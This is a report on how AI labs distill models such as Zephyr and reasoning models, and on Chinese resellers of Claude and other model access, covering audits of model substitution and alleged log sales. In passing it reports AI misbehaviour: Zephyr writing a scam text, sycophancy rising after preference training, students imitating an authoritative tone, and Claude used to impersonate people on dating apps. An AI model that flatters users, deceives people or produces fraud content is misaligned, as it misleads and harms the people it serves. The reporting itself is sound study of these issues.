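To find out which stages mattered, the team trained the same base model in four ways and compared the results on two tests graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench scores short conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

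| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on the conversations | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on the conversations, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on the conversations, then preference optimisation | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The model that skipped SFT never properly learned the format of a conversation and kept producing stray formatting after it had answered. The most informative result is in the third row, where training on the top-rated answers as ordinary text made the model worse. Training on the contrast between those answers and rejected ones improved the model on MT-Bench, but the gain on AlpacaEval is smaller than the margin of error.

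With longer training, Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. This put it ahead of Meta's Llama 2 Chat (6.86), a model ten times its size trained with human feedback, but behind GPT-3.5-Turbo (7.94) and GPT-4 (8.99). It was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding. GPT-4 helped to create the training data and then graded the results, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to give higher scores to models distilled from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Zephyr learning to produce answers that GPT-4 scores highly.

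### The loss that preference optimisation uses

Zephyr used a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO. It minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
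- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student currently gives to a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability according to the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from the end of SFT.
- $\Delta(y)$ therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely an answer has become since then.
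- $\beta$ controls how closely the student stays to the reference model. With a large $\beta$, a small change in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down, so the student moves less. Zephyr used 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value is the probability the student implicitly gives to the preferred answer being the better one.
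- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

At the start of training, the student is identical to the reference model, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both answers, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46. This raises $\sigma$ to 0.61 and lowers the loss to 0.49.

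Each training step makes the student more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

The formula comes from an older and more laborious method. There, developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to maximise the reward, minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model under that objective is

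$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels out, and the difference is $\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, the expression in the DPO loss. Developers can therefore train directly on a fixed list of pairs, with no reward model and no new answers from the student.

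The loss doesn't use the teacher's probabilities. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's main role was to decide which answer counted as $y_w$, so a student can learn a teacher's judgement from pairs written entirely by other models.

### What reasoning models changed

DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions based on Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama. The paper reports that the Qwen versions were trained on about 800,000 examples.

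DeepSeek trained these models with SFT alone, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the distilled model of the same size did significantly better on every benchmark.

R1's reasoning traces were visible to users, and others soon began to collect them. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenR1, OpenThoughts and Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning among the open projects that followed DeepSeek's example.

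The new pipelines train on traces, which are much longer than chatbot answers, and they focus on tasks where software can check the result. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. In the notation of *HEAL* (2026), slightly simplified, the training set is

$$D = \{(q, p, a) \;:\; (p,a)\sim \pi_T(\cdot\mid q),\ \Phi(q,p,a)=1\}$$

For each question $q$, the developer samples a trace $p$ and an answer $a$ from the teacher $\pi_T$, and keeps them only if they pass the check $\Phi$. This is called rejection sampling. Other pipelines use a $\Phi$ that ranks or rewrites the samples. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the choice of $\Phi$ as the main difference between methods.

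Some reasoning models are still trained with preference optimisation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family trained with SFT, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. About half of the preference pairs were made without a judge. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would usually be better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of this kind, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 from longer conversations.

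### From 100,000 prompts to a training set

The figures in this example are assumptions. A developer collects 100,000 mathematics problems and removes 10,000 that are near-copies of others. It then asks the teacher for four answers to each of the remaining 90,000 problems, which takes 360,000 exchanges. The teacher gets all four answers right on 30% of the problems, two of the four right on 50%, and none right on 20%.

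| Step | Problems left | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Collect problems | 100,000 | No answers yet |
| Remove near-copies | 90,000 | No answers yet |
| Sample four answers each | 90,000 | 360,000 answers |
| Keep only correct answers | 72,000 | 198,000 answers |
| Keep at most two per problem | 72,000 | 144,000 examples for SFT |
| Pair a right answer with a wrong one | 45,000 | 45,000 preference pairs |

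The 198,000 correct answers consist of 108,000 from the 27,000 easy problems and 90,000 from the 45,000 medium ones. Easy problems would supply 55% of the training examples, although they made up 30% of the problems. Keeping at most two answers per problem reduces their share of the examples to 37.5%.

Only the middling problems have both right and wrong answers, so only they produce preference pairs. The developer could pair each right answer with each wrong one to get 180,000 pairs, but these would reuse the same answers. Alternatively, a judge that gives scores, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, could rank four correct answers by clarity and produce a pair for almost every problem. If the judge is a commercial model that scores each answer separately, this takes another 360,000 exchanges.

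In the example, the teacher solves 80% of the problems at least once in four attempts, which is realistic. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared two teachers on 1,373 problems, and they solved 79% and 92%. The researchers chose the better teacher and kept resampling the problems it had missed, with up to 64 attempts in a round, until they had correct answers for 1,363 of the 1,373. Hard problems can therefore require many times more exchanges than easy ones.

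At four answers per problem, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have covered 37,500 problems, or fewer if some exchanges were for grading.

### What each stage is worth

The OpenThoughts project provides the most systematic evidence. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on data for mathematics, coding and science. In each experiment, the researchers changed one stage of the pipeline, produced 31,600 examples and used them to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to agents that fix software and operate a computer's command line, with 10,000 examples per experiment and an 8-billion-parameter student model.

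The table gives average scores in percent. The two columns come from different tests, so only comparisons within a cell mean anything.

| Stage | Reasoning (2025) | Agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Best code source 38.8, worst 21.6 | Best 18.8, worst 2.0 |
| Number of sources | Two 41.3, sixteen 36.4 (code) | Four 18.2, one 16.7 |
| Choice of prompts within a source | 4 to 6 points better than random for code and mathematics | 17.4, random 14.1 |
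| Duplicates and answers per prompt | 34.2 to 36.2, no clear pattern (science) | – |
| Filtering answers | GPT check 40.0, random 41.6 (mathematics) | Five or more turns 19.9, no timeouts 18.4 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B 44.2, DeepSeek-R1 42.3 (code) | GLM-4.7 18.2, GPT-5.3-Codex 11.9 |

**Prompts** made the biggest difference in both projects. Within a source, selecting hard prompts worked best. The researchers identified these by asking a model to rate their difficulty or by checking which drew the longest responses.

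Collecting more answers to the same prompts can help up to a point. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen answers per question because this enlarged the dataset cheaply without lowering scores. But when Raoof and colleagues grew their dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, they saw no reliable gain. Scores rose again after they had a model rewrite 997 of the tasks into over 21,000 variants. A developer with unlimited access to a teacher can still run out of good questions, which makes real users' requests valuable.

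**Checking answers** was surprisingly unhelpful for SFT. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried several ways of choosing the better half. No method clearly beat training on all the answers, and in mathematics a random half did better than the half a GPT model had verified. One likely reason is that a long trace with a wrong final answer still contains many sound steps. Another is that checking removes mostly hard problems, which student models learn most from. If this result holds more widely, the developer in the example above gained little by discarding 162,000 wrong answers before SFT, although it still had to identify them to build preference pairs.

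**The strongest teacher** did not produce the best students in either project. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, by 23 points on one science test, yet students learned more from QwQ. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five agent teachers on the tests but produced the weakest students. This may be partly because OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning traces, while the open teachers' reasoning is available in full. The match between teacher and student probably matters too, since *Capacity-Dependent Effects* also concludes that how useful a teacher's data is depends on how well it fits what the student already does.

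**Preference optimisation** has weaker support in recent work than in Zephyr. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs made by one strong and one weak model raised average benchmark scores by only 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in several set-ups. Using many different pairs of models increased one of those gains from 0.55 to 1.45 points. Training on pairs can also cause unintended behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users' opinions more than doubled during the preference stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone had less of this effect than training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone.

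Guha and colleagues combined the best choices to build a final dataset of 1.2 million examples. The 7-billion-parameter model they trained on it averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, compared with 24.0% for the model they started from and 42.9% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Raoof and colleagues used 100,000 agent traces to raise a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.8% to 44.8% over seven tests, 3.9 points above the best earlier model of that kind with open training data.

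Finding those choices took a lot of computing time. Each of the agent project's training runs on 10,000 examples took 160 hours of chip time, so a hundred of them would take 16,000 hours. This supports Toner's point that a distiller still has a lot of its own work to do after collecting the teacher's responses.

### How much distillation can deliver

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that the gains from distillation were mostly illusory. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

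The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the trained model 81%. The trained model's rate was close to ChatGPT's own when it answered a second time. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the untrained model's. Raters who lacked expert knowledge or time could easily mistake that tone for accuracy.

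Narrow imitation worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on general conversations. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of the test, it scored 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. They argued that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, so developers would gain more from a better base model.

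The results since 2025 seem to contradict the earlier findings on imitation only partly. OpenThoughts produced the largest gains on the kinds of test its data covered, and in that respect it resembles the narrow imitation that had already worked. On a mathematics competition held out of the experiments, the final model scored 42.7%, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields, the final model scored 10.2% and the starting model 12.7%. Scores that low may mostly reflect guessing, but they give no sign that the student gained broad knowledge.

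A student model can now learn from long traces a method of working that applies to many problems. Base models have also improved, and Gudibande and colleagues had tried only simple SFT. They noted that using the teacher to provide feedback might improve the results. Their finding about style is still a good reason not to judge a student by how its answers read.

Student models can copy a teacher's caution as part of its style. Gudibande and colleagues' models produced less toxic text as training went on, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. Zephyr's developers, by contrast, filtered their data for helpfulness and did not work on safety. When they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a note that it was for educational purposes.

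Other researchers accept that distillation works but doubt that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Zephyr and Olmo 3, responded to Anthropic's accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team. He took the Moonshot and MiniMax cases more seriously. He estimated that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the two labs would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT data.

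Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but his assumption may be too high. A single step of agentic work can be one short command, so the real total could be much lower. He also points out that data from a new teacher sometimes makes a student worse, which fits the OpenThoughts results.

Lambert's main argument is that during reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's responses can't replace them. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes SFT on a teacher's traces as the start of a long process and says its share of the final result is shrinking. He was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is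 becoming more important. Lambert considers the strongest models too expensive to use as graders at the scale of reinforcement learning, and the benefit too small.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and calls the effect "oversold". It argues that a teacher's traces mainly give reinforcement learning a starting point, and that a developer could reach that point without a teacher by repeatedly training a model on the best of its own attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone and showed that a strong base model can learn to reason without any examples. However, R1-Zero's output was harder to read and mixed languages.

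The post also compares distillation with the American practice of paying experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The author argues that Chinese laboratories could hire experts too, but that using a model is far cheaper. This is a good reason to think the laboratories could manage without Claude, and it also supports Anthropic's claim that distillation saves them money.

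Both writers have some stake in the question, since Lambert's team and Zyphra train on other models' outputs. But experiments by Raoof and colleagues partly test the writers' argument. Without teacher traces, reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%. After SFT on a modest set of traces, the model scored 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 21.7%. The traces were essential for a student of this size, though a much larger base model might not have needed them.

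The sceptics are right that a developer may not need many traces. In the same project, a model trained on 10,000 traces and then with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9% over seven tests, about the same as one trained on 100,000 traces alone (27.4%). The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to their value. A small collection could help a laboratory a great deal when it enters a field where its own model can't yet solve any problems, but add almost nothing where the model is already competent. Lambert makes a similar point, giving research-level physics as an example of a field where American models are well ahead.

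Distillation is also better suited to catching up with leading models than to surpassing them. DeepSeek's researchers called it economical and effective, but wrote that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

If American companies managed to cut off access completely, Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data. Developers could also switch to open models as teachers, such as QwQ-32B and GLM-4.7, which the two OpenThoughts projects chose. No provider can block access to copies that people have already downloaded. But Alibaba and Zhipu, which made these models, also face distillation accusations, so a student of either model might still learn something indirectly from a closed one.

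## How resellers sell access to restricted models

Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories it accused in February reached Claude through resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站). Transfer stations sell to anyone in China who wants access to an American model, and AI laboratories are unusual customers.

Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. The figure comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* and rests on one occupant's count of six resellers among roughly 30 tenants. The resellers advertise openly on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram. They take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so customers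 don't need a foreign bank card.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the business more fully, based partly on informal conversations and developers' public discussions. Almost nobody runs the whole chain. Merchants supply accounts, and the transfer station forwards customers' requests through them. The customers include programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

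Many operators are individuals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers from the published code of research projects. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration in China. According to Qian, Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, which most transfer stations skip. Small ones usually go unpunished, but the risk of punishment increases as the business grows, so operators have a reason to stay small.

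*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency also helps sustain the market. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

### How a request travels

A programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude to fix a bug would use a transfer station like this:

1. The programmer sets their coding software to send its requests to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's.
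2. The reseller picks an account from its pool and forwards the request from a server outside China.
3. Anthropic runs Claude, charges the usage to that account and returns the response to the reseller.
4. The reseller passes the response to the programmer and deducts the price from their balance.

Legitimate routing services such as OpenRouter forward requests in much the same way, but they have agreements with the providers and charge standard rates. Zhang and colleagues define "shadow APIs" as services that sell access in restricted regions, use their own credentials and do not document how they reach the model. Of the 17 they identified, 11 ran on open-source software that companies also use for legitimate purposes, so a reseller cannot be identified by its software alone.

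Anthropic sees only the reseller's account and the programmer sees only what the reseller sends back, so neither can easily tell if the reseller replaces the model, changes the token count or keeps a copy of everything.

### Why access can cost less than the official price

Qian reports that resellers usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the customer pays 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Qian says discounts typically range from 70% to 90% and sometimes reach 95%.

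A reseller that bought its tokens honestly could not charge so little. The table below gives an example in which a customer uses $100 worth of tokens and pays $14. The reseller's costs are assumptions.

| What the reseller supplies | Cost to the reseller | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at the official price | $100 | −$86 |
| Claude through a shared flat-rate subscription | $10 | +$4 |
| Claude through an account that a stolen card pays for | $1 | +$13 |
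| A cheap open model with Claude's name on it | $3 | +$11 |

Reselling a subscription works because providers charge a fixed monthly price, and a heavy user can get much more from a plan than the same money would buy at the API's per-token price. A reseller uses more of the plan by dividing it among several customers. Qian also lists other sources of cheap access, including free trial credit, other people's unused allowances, and discounts meant for companies and universities.

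Fraud can make access even cheaper. Matt Lenhard's July 2026 investigation of the market, summarised by Willison (2026), found that some resellers abused free trials or sent requests through other companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, and some used stolen credit cards or reversed their payments afterwards. Anthropic says resellers also use false identities and stolen API keys, the credentials that software uses to charge requests to an account. It says they often use keys belonging to legitimate companies and individuals.

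Nobody has established how much of the supply comes from theft, and Qian considers the share difficult to verify. Anthropic's phrase "fraudulent accounts" can also cover accounts opened under a false name but paid for in full, so it does not show how much of the access is stolen.

The discount may also be smaller than it looks. A coding agent resends much of the same text with each request, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account. A reseller that keeps switching accounts loses this saving. If nine-tenths of a request is repeated text billed at a tenth of the normal price, sending it directly to the provider costs 10% + 90% × 10% = 19% of the full price. A customer whose reseller charges 14% of the full price for everything therefore saves about 26% on the text they send, not 86%. Qian notes that some resellers may also inflate token use deliberately,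 but that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from the side effects of switching accounts.

### Why networks survive bans

If Anthropic banned 500 accounts in a day from the network of over 20,000 that it described in February, it would remove less than 2.5% of them. The reseller could send its customers' requests through the remaining accounts, and the customers might not notice. To close the network, Anthropic would have to ban accounts faster than the merchants could replace them.

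Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters". They spread requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*. A single platform may therefore receive only part of a network's requests.

The division of labour also helps the business survive bans. A ban removes accounts but not the merchants who supplied them or the customers who want Claude, and Qian says a new proxy can be running within hours. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie. Qian expects the market to adapt by using faked or borrowed identities, including those of people in poorer countries, who could later suffer the consequences of fraud committed in their names.

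The market outlasts individual resellers. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the 17 resellers they identified had closed by the time they finished their paper, which does not attribute the closures to bans. Bans and identity checks can also raise costs for resellers that stay open, but there are no published figures on how much prices have risen as a result.

### Who the customers are

The demand comes largely from people who want the models for ordinary work. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian lists professors, students and hobbyists among the users of transfer stations.

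Research papers provide firmer evidence. Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of which sent requests to a shadow API. By searching GitHub for the same API addresses, they linked the 17 resellers to 187 papers, including 116 published at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Most of the researchers who wrote these papers worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

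Other customers use resold access to deceive people. In September Anthropic described a group that ran dating apps and used Claude to pose as real people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The vast majority of the group's accounts were affiliated with Chinese proxy networks. This activity was unrelated to distillation, but the group used the same type of reseller.

No provider or reseller has published a breakdown of the traffic, so the claim that most of it is ordinary use is an inference, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. A programmer whose coding agent sends 300 requests on each of 250 working days makes 75,000 requests a year. The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February equal the annual use of about 170 such programmers. The largest campaign Anthropic has since reported, 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, equals that of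 about 2,000. A market that serves programmers across China could easily have many more customers than that, although one laboratory might still account for most of a particular reseller's traffic.

Qian criticises Anthropic and the White House for treating proxies as tools that a few laboratories designed to extract models. The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, which had described the proxies as commercial services with other customers. But Qian is right that the laboratories are using an existing market. If they all stopped distilling Claude, resellers would still have a reason to maintain their account pools, because programmers use them too.

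### Do customers get the model they pay for?

Zhang and colleagues chose three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H, and bought access to eight models from each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the audit provides no direct evidence about Claude. They then compared the 24 resold versions with the official ones.

The researchers identified the models with a fingerprinting method called LLMmap. It sends a fixed set of questions, turns the responses into a list of numbers and finds the known model whose list is closest. All eight official versions matched correctly, but 11 of the 24 resold versions (45.83%) matched a different model.

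| Fingerprint result | A | E | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the advertised model | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Matches, but is unusually far from the official version | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Matches a different model | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Six of the 11 mismatches look like substitutions of a cheaper model. Requests for GPT-5 through A and E produced responses closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu. H's GPT-4o-mini resembled a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and its DeepSeek-Chat resembled a small Google model. A and H both seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. A seventh mismatch pointed to a particular version of DeepSeek's V3 model.

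The other four are harder to explain as cheating, because each matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised. For example, two resellers' versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have moved customers to whatever model was available, or the fingerprinting may have confused closely related models.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap's error rate on six services of their own, three of which secretly replaced the advertised model with another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the services that supplied the advertised model in 3% of its decisions and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a false-positive rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 resold versions should have failed by accident, so 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong. They are weaker evidence about which model was running, because LLMmap can only choose from models it has been set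 up to recognise. A reseller that adds its own instructions to every request might also make a genuine model look unfamiliar.

The researchers therefore ran a statistical test of whether a reseller's responses and the official ones came from the same distribution. On difficult science questions, the test found a difference for 16 of the 24 versions, including all eight sold by A. On a mathematics competition, it found a difference for 11. The test missed nearly 19% of the substitutions in the trial services, so a pass is only weak evidence that a reseller is supplying the official model.

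The audit's most widely quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the three resold versions averaged about 37%. The researchers tested only three proxies, not 17 as Qian says. All three resold versions had fingerprints that matched the real model, although Qian cites the accuracy gap as evidence of model swapping. Each reseller's answers also agreed with the official ones on almost the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Three resellers swapping models independently would be unlikely to produce such similar figures. A common supplier or a shared setting that interfered with the answers seems more likely, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

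Conversely, a substitute model can score about as well as the real one. When the researchers tested the small Qwen model directly, it answered 42.93% of the science questions correctly, compared with 44.61% for GPT-4o-mini. The gap was wider on the mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. A customer with routine questions might never notice the substitution.

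Official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness under one method of getting around its safeguards, whereas the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would therefore have underestimated the risk from the official model.

The audit is good evidence that popular resellers often fail to deliver the advertised service, but it can't show how common this is across the market. The researchers picked resellers partly for their popularity among academics, and E performed much better than A. Claude resellers may behave better or worse, but they have the same opportunity to cheat and more to gain when the model is expensive.

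### Stored conversations as a second product

A reseller can keep every request and response that passes through its server. For a coding agent, these records include the programmer's instructions, parts of their code, the commands Claude ran and the results. Qian says some Chinese developers think resellers make their real profit by selling these logs, and offer cheap access mainly to attract customers.

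Such conversations give a lab fresh prompts from real work, which the OpenThoughts results suggest are valuable. They often also show whether an answer worked, for example when the code passes its tests or the programmer moves on to the next task.

Stored conversations also have drawbacks. A laboratory that queries Claude itself can choose the questions and ask for several answers to each, whereas a stored conversation usually has only one answer per question. It also contains only what Anthropic sent to the reseller, which normally includes a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the raw reasoning. If the reseller swapped Claude for another model, such as Qwen, the laboratory may train on that model's answers without knowing it.

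The price of direct access also limits what transcripts are worth. A laboratory that can get $100 worth of new exchanges from a reseller for $14 has little reason to pay much more than $14 for old ones, unless it values the real prompts highly. At that price, a single sale could not cover the $86 that a reseller would lose by buying the tokens at full price. But the reseller can sell the same transcripts several times, and its customers have already paid for them. Log sales could therefore add a lot to a reseller's profits without being the main reason for the discount.

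Evidence of a regular trade in logs is limited. Qian writes that nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them, although elsewhere in the article she says the data "demonstrably" reaches other markets. She points to several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face that give no clear source. The datasets show that people share Claude's outputs, but those outputs could have come from someone's own paid account.

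*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security also cautioned developers in June about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on these platforms. The ministry has its own reasons to discourage people from sending Chinese code and documents abroad, so its warning is only modest evidence that the trade is widespread.

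### The allegations against SenseTime and MiniMax

Anthropic reported in September that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them in its distillation pipeline. The vendors got the transcripts from intermediaries, such as apps and routing services, that logged their users' conversations.

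If this is accurate, SenseTime could have trained on Claude's answers without sending Claude any of the original questions. Anthropic says SenseTime did use Claude for other parts of the work, including writing the pipeline and starting and monitoring training runs. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases this way, because pipeline code often identifies the data it reads. Anthropic does not explain how it knew, name the vendors or say how many transcripts SenseTime bought.

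Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, the company behind the largest of the February campaigns, set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax probably created it to collect customers' conversations for training.

The choice of models is weak evidence of that purpose. Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly but not American ones, so any reseller might concentrate on the American ones. A secret subsidiary would avoid selling its parent's models if it wanted to hide the link. The case depends much more on whether MiniMax owns the reseller and whether the reseller's logs reached MiniMax's training data. Anthropic does not name the shell company, publish ownership records or describe any transfer of logs, so outsiders can't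 check either point.

Neither company appears to have answered these allegations publicly. TMTPost's opinion piece *Anthropic之恶* ("The Evil of Anthropic") reported on 18 September that Alibaba had denied wrongdoing and that most of the other companies in Anthropic's report had not responded publicly. It also noted that no independent party had checked Anthropic's data. The day after Anthropic published the report, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she was not familiar with the details and that China opposed distortions of fact and smears against it, according to HK01's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*.

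MiniMax did respond to a separate complaint about customers' data in November. That complaint concerned the cloud service on which MiniMax runs its own models, not the alleged reseller. According to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, the security firm Dragos had sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and watched for anyone opening them. Someone or something repeatedly opened links sent to MiniMax's cloud, even when the customer had asked it not to store data. One link turned up weeks later in a workplace chat, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

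MiniMax said its security system had collected links and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it did not keep full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. Automatic checks could explain most of the visits, but they less easily explain the link in the chat, unless security staff were discussing it. The episode shows that a customer can't rely on a request not to store data, but it does not support Anthropic's claim about the shell company. Researchers could use the same method to test transfer stations.

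### Why providers cannot easily see these purchases

Conversations that a reseller saves from ordinary customers have little of the repetition that exposed the February campaigns, because the customers make normal requests for different purposes, such as debugging a payment system or translating a manual. Anthropic may notice that the accounts belong to a reseller, but the requests don't identify a laboratory that might buy the transcripts months later.

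The reseller sells the transcripts to another business, and Anthropic has no access to the seller's server or the buyer's training data. The buyer doesn't need a Claude account. Anthropic can close the reseller's accounts to reduce the supply of new transcripts, but it can't recall those already sold. Closing every transfer station wouldn't end the trade either, because the intermediaries in the SenseTime case included third-party apps, some of which may have had legitimate access to Claude.

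Purchased transcripts also make Anthropic's figures a less useful measure of how much each laboratory obtained. A count of the requests that Anthropic attributes to a laboratory leaves out exchanges that the laboratory bought but a reseller's ordinary customers generated. A laboratory with a low count may have collected little from Claude, or it may have bought the transcripts it needed.

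## Alibaba and Zhipu: collecting and cleaning reasoning traces

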